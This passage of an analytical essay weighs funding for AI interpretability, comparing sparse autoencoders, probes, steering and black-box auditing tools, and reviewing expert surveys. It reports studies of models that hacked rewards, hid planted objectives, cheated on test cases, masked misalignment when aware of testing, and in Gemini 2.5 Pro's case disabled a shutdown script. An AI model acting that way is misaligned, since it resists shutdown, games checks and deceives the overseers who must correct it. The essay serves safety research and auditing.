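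The July results strengthen the case for allocating resources to reading models' internals much more than the case for allocating them to full understanding. The lens is an average of linear effects, and researchers can use it without reverse-engineering the underlying circuits.

### Is full understanding a sensible aim?

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues for full understanding of models, mainly because it would make debugging easier and safety methods more durable. He compares shallow fixes to flipping settings in broken software until it works again. You don't know why it works, so you don't know when it will stop. If developers understood why a safety method worked, they would have a better idea of which changes to future models would break it.

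Gao also thinks the field can measure its progress. Researchers can write down an explanation of a feature, predict the feature's activations from the explanation alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real values. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation was good. Current techniques score zero on the strictest tests, which Gao takes as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve, though a sceptic could fairly call it a reason to stop. He proposes working up to large models from small ones. Researchers would first build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2.

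A commenter on Gao's post raised an objection that is hard to answer. If "full understanding" means that a person can answer any question about a model, the goal is unattainable, because models absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Looking up the relevant part of the model for each question would not solve this, because the person would still have to account for all the other detail to show that none of it overturns the answer. If they settle for a well-supported answer without that guarantee, their aim is similar to that of pragmatic interpretability.

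Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, note that the parameters of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. They argue that if this were possible without losing anything important, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model in the first place. The compression loses the long tail of unusual cases, where safety problems often occur.

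This argument succeeds against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but few people want one. A mechanic can find out why a car won't start without holding the entire design in mind. The commenter's version is stronger because it also applies to explanations that people look up piece by piece, and it refutes any claim that interpretability offers a guarantee. It does little to weaken Gao's comparison to a debugger, since programmers use debuggers every day without guarantees.

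The best defence of the ambitious programme came from another commenter on Gao's post, who argued that pragmatic methods mostly find a signal and use it to change the model. The more developers use the signal, the more their training favours models that evade it. Deep understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem, and it might be harder to evade. This commenter called an agenda "promising" if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour.

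The disagreement here is mostly about time. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years will see little value in a ten-year programme unless AI can do most of it. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. But Nanda makes an exception for automated research. He says he can't reason well about what thousands of years' worth of AI labour on interpretability would produce, and he thinks such labour is reasonably likely to arrive before superintelligence. That could justify a small programme now if it would give the automated researchers good problems and good measures of success.

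### What the track record supports

Hendrycks and Hiscott base much of their case on the field's past results. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but it responded to another kind when researchers tried a different dataset. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs then did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should scale the work down but not end it.

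Some of these failures count for less than others. Saliency maps show which inputs matter but don't explain internal steps, so their failures are poor evidence about reverse-engineering. The essay, from May 2025, also predates the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit and the J-space results. Still, it is worrying that several neat explanations of a single component failed when somebody changed the data.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford replies that the field has already produced practical improvements. In 2013 researchers used an interpretability method to find a record-setting image classifier, and later the discovery of induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated pattern, led to better versions of another type of language model. These examples are good evidence that interpretability teaches people something true about networks, but they do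 little to show that it reduces risk. Segerie also cited the usefulness of induction heads for new designs, but he counted it as a harm because it helped make AI more capable.

Segerie's sharpest claim about safety, that detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, has held up less well since he made it in 2023. OpenAI researchers later examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat its reward system. An SAE feature that they associated with a toxic persona was noticeably more active in this version than in ordinary GPT-4o, though both scored 0% on the researchers' main measure of misalignment. Interpretability therefore revealed a difference that the behavioural score missed, but this is some way short of catching a scheming model.

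Hendrycks and Hiscott instead favor representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity spread over many neurons without first explaining the circuits. They say researchers have already used it to make models more honest and harder to jailbreak. Most of this work is steering and probing, which the Shallow Review's broader categories include in white-box work. Their proposed cut would therefore fall mainly on reverse-engineering and SAEs, which make up about a tenth of the field's recent output, and might leave the rest with more money than before. They accept the MRI comparison for representation engineering, since a real MRI shows which regions of a brain are active but can't follow a thought neuron by neuron.

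### Breakthroughs that nobody could have justified in advance

Some defenders of basic research object to testing theories of impact at all. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this objection to Segerie in 2023. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical value. He thought interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was reason enough to pursue it.

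Ngo returned to the point in December 2025, when Nanda's team published its pragmatic approach. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially if they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years. He thought that much of AI safety had become "marginalist", meaning people looked for small reductions in risk and no longer tried to solve the problem. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most.

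Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe small steps can reduce the risk substantially. He said most of the world's progress happens that way, so anyone who thinks small steps can work on this problem should generally prefer them.

Ngo and Shah could both be right, because Shah is talking about how often each kind of progress happens and Ngo about how much the rare kind is worth. Suppose an incremental project reliably removes one unit of risk, while a curiosity-driven project has a 1% chance of removing 200. The curiosity-driven project is then worth twice as much on average, but only a fifth as much if its chance is 0.1%. Nobody can tell 1% from 0.1% in advance, so the argument can justify funding some open-ended research but can't determine how much.

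History is also a biased guide to the value of curiosity-driven research. People remember Newton's mechanics, but he pursued alchemy for years with the same curiosity and got nothing comparable from it. Another participant in the 2025 discussion added that curiosity had driven much of AI's development, and so had helped create the danger.

Ngo's argument applies to any deep scientific programme, including mathematical theories of learning, so it supports funding basic research in general but gives no particular reason to favour interpretability over other basic research. One of Ngo's critics made this point in 2023, arguing that researchers who want a principled theory of deep learning could work on the theory directly and use interpretability to find out where it fails. Ngo replied that such theories leave out the connection between networks and the real world, which interpretability had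 begun to expose. He also agreed, given Segerie's figures, that the field was probably overweighting interpretability among newcomers. In one 2023 training course, 14 of 16 final projects had been about it.

Nanda's team also wants some curiosity-driven work to continue, but suspects that there is already too much of it because researchers enjoy it. A funder who agrees can set aside a fixed sum for basic research and choose researchers by the quality of their past discoveries, without asking them for a theory of impact, but should still ask for one from all other projects.

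### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a large share for interpretability need a case in which it found a serious problem that nobody had planted, in a model that was passing its other tests, and the model's later behaviour confirmed the finding. One such case would make the alarms credible. To support anything like Amodei's scanner, they would also need catch rates and false-alarm rates for many different flaws, measured by auditors who don't know which models are flawed. Those rates would have to hold up after developers had trained the models in ways that might hide the evidence.

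Gao's programme does not promise a working detector soon, so the requirement for it is different. His team should be able to score above zero on one of the strict measures, using parts of a model that someone else picks at random. He concedes that randomly chosen neurons are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolates. If several years of work improved results only on the hand-picked cases, that would count heavily against the programme.

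Critics also have to show more than that interpretability is unreliable, because the alternatives are unreliable too. Those who favour chain-of-thought monitoring would have to show that it catches the same problems when a model has reasons to keep its plans out of the text. Hendrycks and Hiscott would have to show that representation engineering still works on new models and unusual cases when nobody understands the mechanism, since they say unusual cases are where mechanistic explanations fail.

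## Testing interpretability against simpler methods

Several groups have compared interpretability tools with simpler methods on the same tasks. SAEs have done worse than the simpler methods in most of these comparisons. Probes, which also read a model's activations but take very little compute to train, have done well. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against SAEs than against studying model internals in general.

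### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison starts with a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed this rule in their sparse autoencoder (SAE) experiments, published in March 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, a measure that can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

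For a fair comparison, both methods also need the same data. A probe learns from labelled examples of a property, while an SAE learns its features without labels, and somebody then has to work out which feature matches the property. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. When they used machine-written labels to choose the SAE feature, it detected concepts with a score of 0.695. (The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When they chose the feature using the probe's labelled examples, the score rose to 0.917, against 0.940 for the probe, so about nine-tenths of the original gap came from choosing the wrong feature.

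A weak baseline can make an SAE look better than it is. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE-based classifiers slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting biology-related misuse. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the same advantage elsewhere in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. SAE probes that used only the end of each text beat the baseline 2.2% of the time. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the whole text but the baseline still used only the end. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use the whole text too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but repeatedly saw the advantage shrink against stronger baselines.

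The test conditions should differ from the training conditions, because a monitor in real use will receive inputs that its makers didn't foresee. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that picked out English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences it scored 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

The resources a method uses include labelled data, computing power and the hours researchers spend tuning it. An SAE takes a lot of computing power to train, but anyone can then reuse it for whatever features it contains. A probe takes little computing power but needs a new set of labelled examples for every property. SAEs therefore make most sense when researchers have very many properties to look for or don't know which ones matter. Most experiments so far have tested one known property at a time,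 which suits probes.

### Detecting known properties

Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, Google's open model. Some of the roughly 4,000 training prompts used a jailbreak to disguise a harmful request, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 test prompts came from other sources and included jailbreaks and harmless but harmful-looking requests of kinds that were not in the training data.

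An ordinary linear probe coped better with the new jailbreaks than a probe built from a few SAE features. The team had expected the reverse, since the SAE probe would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples, and a combination of about 20 fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

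Part of the reason is that the SAE discarded relevant information. When a linear probe read the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. A tester who used only familiar prompts would have missed the problem.

The SAEs did help the team find a mistake in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such patterns before training the linear probe, so the probe's near-perfect score is partly due to the SAE. Simpler methods might also have found the mistake. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a similar flaw in another dataset through an SAE feature, then found they could also identify it by running a linear probe over ordinary text and looking at what activated it most.

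Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging grammar, because a single task might be a bad match for the method. They started with five standard ways to train a classifier, picked whichever did best on one part of the data, and scored it on another part. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the final scores improved. Choosing the classifier before the final test avoids the common practice of trying many versions of a new method and reporting the one that happened to do best on that test, which makes the method look better than it is.

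With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when the researchers cut the training examples to as few as two or made one of the two answers rare. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, did better on average than SAE probes when the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, and when they changed the style or language of the test texts. Newer SAE designs helped slightly, but the gain could be due to chance.

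In the most interesting exception, one SAE feature's predictions often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the feature was often right. By a majority vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the single feature was more accurate than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. An SAE learns its features without labels, so it can't absorb labeling errors, but this advantage matters only when the labels are bad.

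Related tests mostly had similar results. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Other researchers found that suppressing SAE features worked less well than simpler methods for removing bioweapons knowledge from a model. SAEs did better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled examples were scarce, but Smith and colleagues consider that a niche case because the concept is so simple. Their team cut back its basic SAE research after all these results.

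AxBench tested both white-box and black-box detection on 500 concepts. The linear probe scored 0.940, and an even simpler white-box method, which subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it, scored 0.942. A separate language model, asked whether the concept was present, scored 0.929. The simple white-box methods were therefore about as accurate as the black-box judge, and they need much less compute to run on every message. The test was fairly easy, though, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

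For a property that people can name and label, there is a strong case for funding probes and a weak one for funding SAEs. The SAE designs themselves have produced no detection result in 2026 that would reverse this. One possible reason is the low recovery rates reported in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

### Steering a model's behaviour

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method could get a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

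score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any part makes the whole score zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question gets a zero.

Prompting, where a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters, scored 0.615, and SAEs scored 0.165. The gap between prompting and SAEs was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models, where prompting scored about 1.07 and SAEs scored below 0.2. The linear probe, which had detected concepts so well, scored only 0.098. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it, so a method's success at one task is poor evidence of its success at the other.

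Steering through activations shows some promise. Wu and colleagues designed a method that learns a single direction for both detection and steering, and it scored 0.543.

The SAE result has since improved. AxBench took its descriptions of SAE features from an automatic pipeline, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge tends to describe individual words and miss abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead matched features to people's tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each. For several sites, SAE steering then came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained behind prompting.

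This is a partial rebuttal, as Jørgensen and Hansen say themselves. By keeping only the best matches, they tested SAEs on concepts that the SAEs happened to represent well. They also took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on their simpler concepts than on AxBench's, so LoRA might have done better on them too. The result does show that AxBench's SAE score of 0.165 was low partly because the labels were bad, and that someone could raise it without training a better SAE.

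Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE steering for products, because they see it as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is more useful for checking explanations of features. If amplifying a feature labeled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, the label is probably right.

Prompting also had an advantage in AxBench, because companies train chat models to follow instructions and the benchmark used harmless ones. Safety researchers can't always rely on this advantage, since a model that had learned to conceal a goal might not reveal it when told to. Steering changes the activations directly, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

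### Finding hidden flaws

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. These games are a better test of discovery tools, because the auditors don't know what to look for and have no labelled examples to train a probe on.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams audited a model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward system, and three teams detected it. SAEs could help expose the objective, but searching the model's training data for passages with a similar meaning also worked well, so the game is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify these models, but that doesn't show that SAEs would have been.

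Human auditors are slow, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead. The researchers made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

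| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
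| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. The five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and concealed it less robustly, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models with more robust concealment.

SAEs gave little benefit overall on any type of model, but they helped in some individual cases. When the agent could only chat with one model, it exposed that model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, after the SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. However, the agent succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools that used a helper.

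Useful evidence from a tool didn't always help the agent. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Tests that don't require an investigator to act on a tool's output may therefore overstate how much the tool helps. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2025, comparing black-box and white-box ways of extracting a model's secrets.

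The black-box tools also won in large part because of the helper model. It wrote many varied inputs and could take hints from the agent, while the SAE and two other white-box tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. Without a helper, the winning tools were no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues put considerable work into filtering the white-box output, but nobody knows how those tools would rank if a helper chose their prompts too. An allocator could reasonably conclude from these numbers that automating the investigation matters more than choosing between white-box and black-box methods.

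In the hardest cases, where models had learned from example conversations and concealed their behaviour most robustly, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Auditors may do better with white-box methods if they also have a copy of the model from before its final training. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) had an agent compare activations from before and after that training, and the agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompting did. But Elias Kempf and colleagues (2026) later reported that simple language-model baselines are competitive at comparing models. Minder's result also suggests that planted flaws leave unusually clear traces, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to detect with white-box tools.

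### Tools that describe activations in words

A tool that writes plain English might help an agent that can't use SAE features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A vague description makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training should favour informative ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post for general readers, contrasts these descriptions with the output of SAEs, which is still complex.

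In a forum summary with the same title as the paper, the researchers report that auditing agents with this tool outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This matters because searching the training data was a strong rival to SAEs in the 2025 auditing game, but outside auditors often won't have that data.

This is the most encouraging 2026 comparison for interpretability, but it needs independent confirmation. The tool's developers ran the test. They used a deliberately misaligned model, and AuditBench shows that rankings can depend on how a model acquired its flaw. The developers have released their code, along with trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so other groups can repeat the work.

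They also admit that the descriptions are imperfect. A description could contain enough accurate information to rebuild the activation and still include a false detail. An auditor who reads that a model is "planning to mislead the user" has good reason to look for misleading behaviour but hasn't yet shown that there is any.

### Cases from frontier models

Most of the comparisons above used open models much smaller than the best commercial ones. A few other cases come from models that were at or near the frontier when researchers studied them.

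In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested raised measured misalignment from 0% to roughly 8%. Despite years of research into finding cleaner directions, SAEs did no better in this audit than steering with a direction from one pair of prompts. The two percentages compare the model with and without steering, so they don't show whether more realistic test scenarios would have revealed the same behaviour.

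AuditBench gives a reason to be careful with the 8%. It found that steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads. Anthropic's test provides better evidence because it measured what the model did, not what it confessed to, but any change to activations can have side effects. Researchers can estimate the size of these effects by steering in random directions at the same strength and measuring how much misbehaviour increases.

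A simpler method worked better than interpretability in Google DeepMind's study of why models sometimes blocked their own shutdown. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through maths problems in a computer terminal and told it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The model could disable the shutdown script, which was in the same terminal, and sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

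White-box methods would have taken a lot of resources to use on such a large model, so the team began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. This test was important because written reasoning can be misleading, and if the explanation had been wrong, the new prompt would probably have changed nothing.

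White-box work is easier to justify when asking or telling the model something interferes with the measurement. Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, and a prompt insisting that the scenario was real might only have made it more suspicious. Gemini's reasoning, by contrast, suggested an explanation that a new prompt could test directly.

AI companies describe such audits in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. According to Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Auditors who read only the model's written output would have missed these cases.

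A company's use of a tool in a release audit is evidence that its staff find the tool helpful. It's weaker evidence of how much the tool adds, because Anthropic develops these methods and decides which findings to publish. To judge the added value, a reader would need to know what the auditors had found before using the tool and how many hours it took them.

### The results side by side

The scores in the first three rows, except the win rates, range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. The steering scores range from 0 to 2.

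| Task | Winner | Margin | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag harmful requests with new jailbreaks | Linear probe | About 0.999; reading an SAE's reconstruction instead lowers the score by 0.04–0.05 | About 4,000 labelled prompts; SAEs need extra training |
| Classify texts from many datasets | Standard classifiers on activations | SAE probes won 8.7% of the time against the best baseline | The same labelled data; SAE probes also need a trained SAE |
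| Detect 500 concepts | Difference of averages, level with a linear probe | 0.942, against 0.929 for asking a language model and 0.695 for SAEs | Under one cent of generated examples per concept |
| Steer answers towards a concept | Prompting | 0.894, against 0.165 for SAEs | One written prompt per concept |
| Steer with better-chosen SAE features | Prompting | SAEs come close to AxBench's LoRA score | Up to a day on one high-end GPU machine for most sites |
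| Find planted flaws in 56 models | Black-box tools with a helper model | Up to 58.0%, against 35.5% for chat alone | Extra model calls, no access to activations |
| Investigate a deliberately misaligned model | Agents with natural language autoencoders | Ahead of baselines in the developers' own test | Training two language models, and access to activations |
| Test Sonnet 4.5 despite its awareness of tests | Simple steering | Measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8% | One pair of prompts, and access to activations |
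| Explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt | It always complied after the change | Reading time and new prompts |

These margins apply to the particular versions of each method that were tested. SAE steering improved a great deal when researchers chose features differently, and Smith and colleagues warn that it is very hard to tell a fixable problem with SAEs from a fundamental one. Simple methods will improve too, since more capable models usually follow prompts better. A more capable auditing agent might also make better use of both a chat window and an SAE. Today's gap doesn't show which methods will improve faster.

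The simpler methods could also lose their advantage with future models. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters, and prompting works only if the model follows the prompt. None of these experiments included a model that was much more capable than its auditors and had developed a hidden goal on its own. The 58% success rate on planted flaws therefore does not estimate the chance that an audit would catch such a model.

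The tests are still useful for rejecting tools that fail even in easy conditions, and for checking new ones. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their agent, so anyone who claims to have a better auditing tool can compare it with the 35.5% that the agent scores by chatting.

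## Using expert surveys and published priority lists

Nobody can test whether reverse-engineering a network would help with a system that doesn't exist yet, so allocators also rely on what experts expect. Some published expert opinion ranks research areas, and some only names areas that deserve support. A list that names both interpretability and AI control without ranking them doesn't help a funder decide how to divide money between them.

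### The 2025 survey

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Fifty-three did, about 10%, between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about. For each area in those categories, they marked how strongly they agreed with two statements, on a scale from 1 to 5:

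- Importance: solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: an extra $10 million over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. These are the areas closest to interpretability, with the number of ratings in brackets:

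| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.20 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
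| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.32 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |

"Validating and applying interpretability methods" covered setting strict tests of whether the methods are reliable, including when used to change a model's behaviour. "Feature and circuit analysis" covered finding features and circuits at scale, and steering. The ranking therefore doesn't show a preference for pragmatic over ambitious interpretability. Steering, which is mostly pragmatic, was part of the area ranked 60th, while research on the mechanisms of reasoning, which is closer to the ambitious programme, ranked 12th.

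Several other approaches ranked no higher than interpretability. Debate between AI systems came 32nd, defences against jailbreaks 51st, and formal verification, which tries to prove that a system is safe, 54th. But monitoring of AI agents came fourth, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities took several of the other top places.

The survey's summary doesn't always match its table. O'Brien and colleagues advise funders to pay for "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong consensus, but the five areas in their scalable oversight category ranked between 32nd and 69th. They may have been thinking of agent monitoring, which they put in a different category.

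### How much the ranks mean

Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis. Their average was 3.43 and the variance of their ratings was 2.95, so the standard error of the average is

√(2.95 / 7) ≈ 0.65

This is roughly how much the average would typically vary if the researchers had surveyed a different seven people from the same pool. Importance averaged about 3.8 across all 76 areas, so feature and circuit analysis was about 0.4 below average, which is less than one standard error.

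The seven raters were divided on feature and circuit analysis, even though their average of 3.43 is close to neutral. Only two sets of whole-number ratings produce this average and variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both sets, most raters thought the area was important, two or three disagreed, and nobody was neutral. Only one area in the survey, verifiable AI architectures, divided its raters more. If one person had answered 5 instead of 1, feature and circuit analysis would have risen from 60th to 49th.

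The tractability ratings add more uncertainty. If the errors in the two averages are independent, the promise score of 10.86 has a standard error of about 2.9. Scores within one standard error would have ranked anywhere from 40th to 73rd.

The top of the table is no more reliable. Three people rated the importance of the first-placed area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, and all gave it a 5, the maximum. Four people rated its tractability. If a fourth person had rated its importance 3, it would have dropped to joint fourth. Averages of a few ratings vary more, so areas with few raters tend to end up at the top or bottom. Six of the top ten areas and all of the bottom three had at most four ratings on each question.

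The gap between validating interpretability methods (13th) and feature and circuit analysis (60th) is better supported. Respondents agreed closely about the former, and its lead of 6.6 points is about twice the standard error of the difference. Both areas belong to the same category, so largely the same people probably rated them, which makes this comparison fairer than most in the table. However, anyone who searches 76 areas for large gaps will find some that are due to chance.

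### The respondents and the questions

O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had cited as examples of each area, and asked respondents to rate only areas they knew. This kept out uninformed guesses, but it meant many respondents were probably rating their own work. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas.

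Researchers overrating their own field would distort the ranking only if some groups did it more than others, which is probably the case. For example, all six areas of research on interactions between AI agents made the top 30. These areas may deserve it, or the handful of people who rated them may have been unusually enthusiastic. Low scores are uncertain for the same reason. Interpretability researchers had as much reason as anyone to favour their own field, so their mediocre ratings for its foundations could be informative, unless they simply rate more strictly.

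The tractability question lowers the scores of slow research. Eliciting latent knowledge, or finding out what a model knows but doesn't state, tied for 19th on importance but came 39th overall because few respondents expected $10 million to achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their definition disadvantages such work, and suggest that this area and the mechanisms of reasoning probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A government with a ten-year research budget should therefore give the importance score more weight than the promise score.

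This doesn't rescue the core of mechanistic interpretability, however. On importance alone, feature and circuit analysis would rank 59th and interpretability foundations 60th.

The importance question has the opposite bias, because respondents must assume success when answering it. Someone who gave Gao's programme a 1% chance of working could still rate its importance 5. The tractability question doesn't correct for this, since researchers can make measurable progress for two years on a problem they will never solve. Multiplying the two scores therefore doesn't give the expected benefit of a grant. The result also leaves out how much money an area already has, which strongly affects the value of the next dollar.

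### Earlier interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR.AI, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts which research direction would most reduce existential risk. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six people in favour and two against. Black-box evaluations and governance research had four supporters each.

The experts' reasons are more useful than the count. Hubinger thought interpretability was essential because nothing else could reliably rule out deception. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, thought black-box evaluations could provide perhaps 85% of what was needed, while interpretability might provide 100% but might not be ready in time. Interpretability still can't rule out deception, and even the best black-box tools in AuditBench missed many planted flaws.

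The interviews and the survey differ too much to show that experts turned against interpretability between 2023 and 2025. The interviewer spoke to different people from those surveyed, and chose them partly because they were easy to reach. He also let them name any research direction, which favours well-known ones, while the survey's respondents rated a fixed list. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, so they are now mainly useful as history.

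### Official and company lists

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the most relevant recent list. It grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It notes that some developers now use interpretability to supplement alignment tests and to monitor models while they run, but that it is unclear how broadly useful new mechanistic techniques are or whether they can compete with simple baselines. It argues that the main goal of safety-focused interpretability should be to find out whether these techniques have practical advantages over existing ones.

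This is more informative than an endorsement because it specifies which kind of interpretability to fund. It is also consistent with the 2025 survey, where validation ranked highest in the interpretability category.

The same document summarises the directions that experts consider most urgent in each policy area, and interpretability isn't among them. Under loss of control, the summary lists tests that still work when a model recognises them, ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and written reasoning that stays honest and readable. These are mostly problems rather than methods, and interpretability could be one way to solve them. For instance, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to try to make a test work on a model that recognised it. A funder should respond to the omission by asking interpretability applicants which of these problems they would help solve, not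 by rejecting them.

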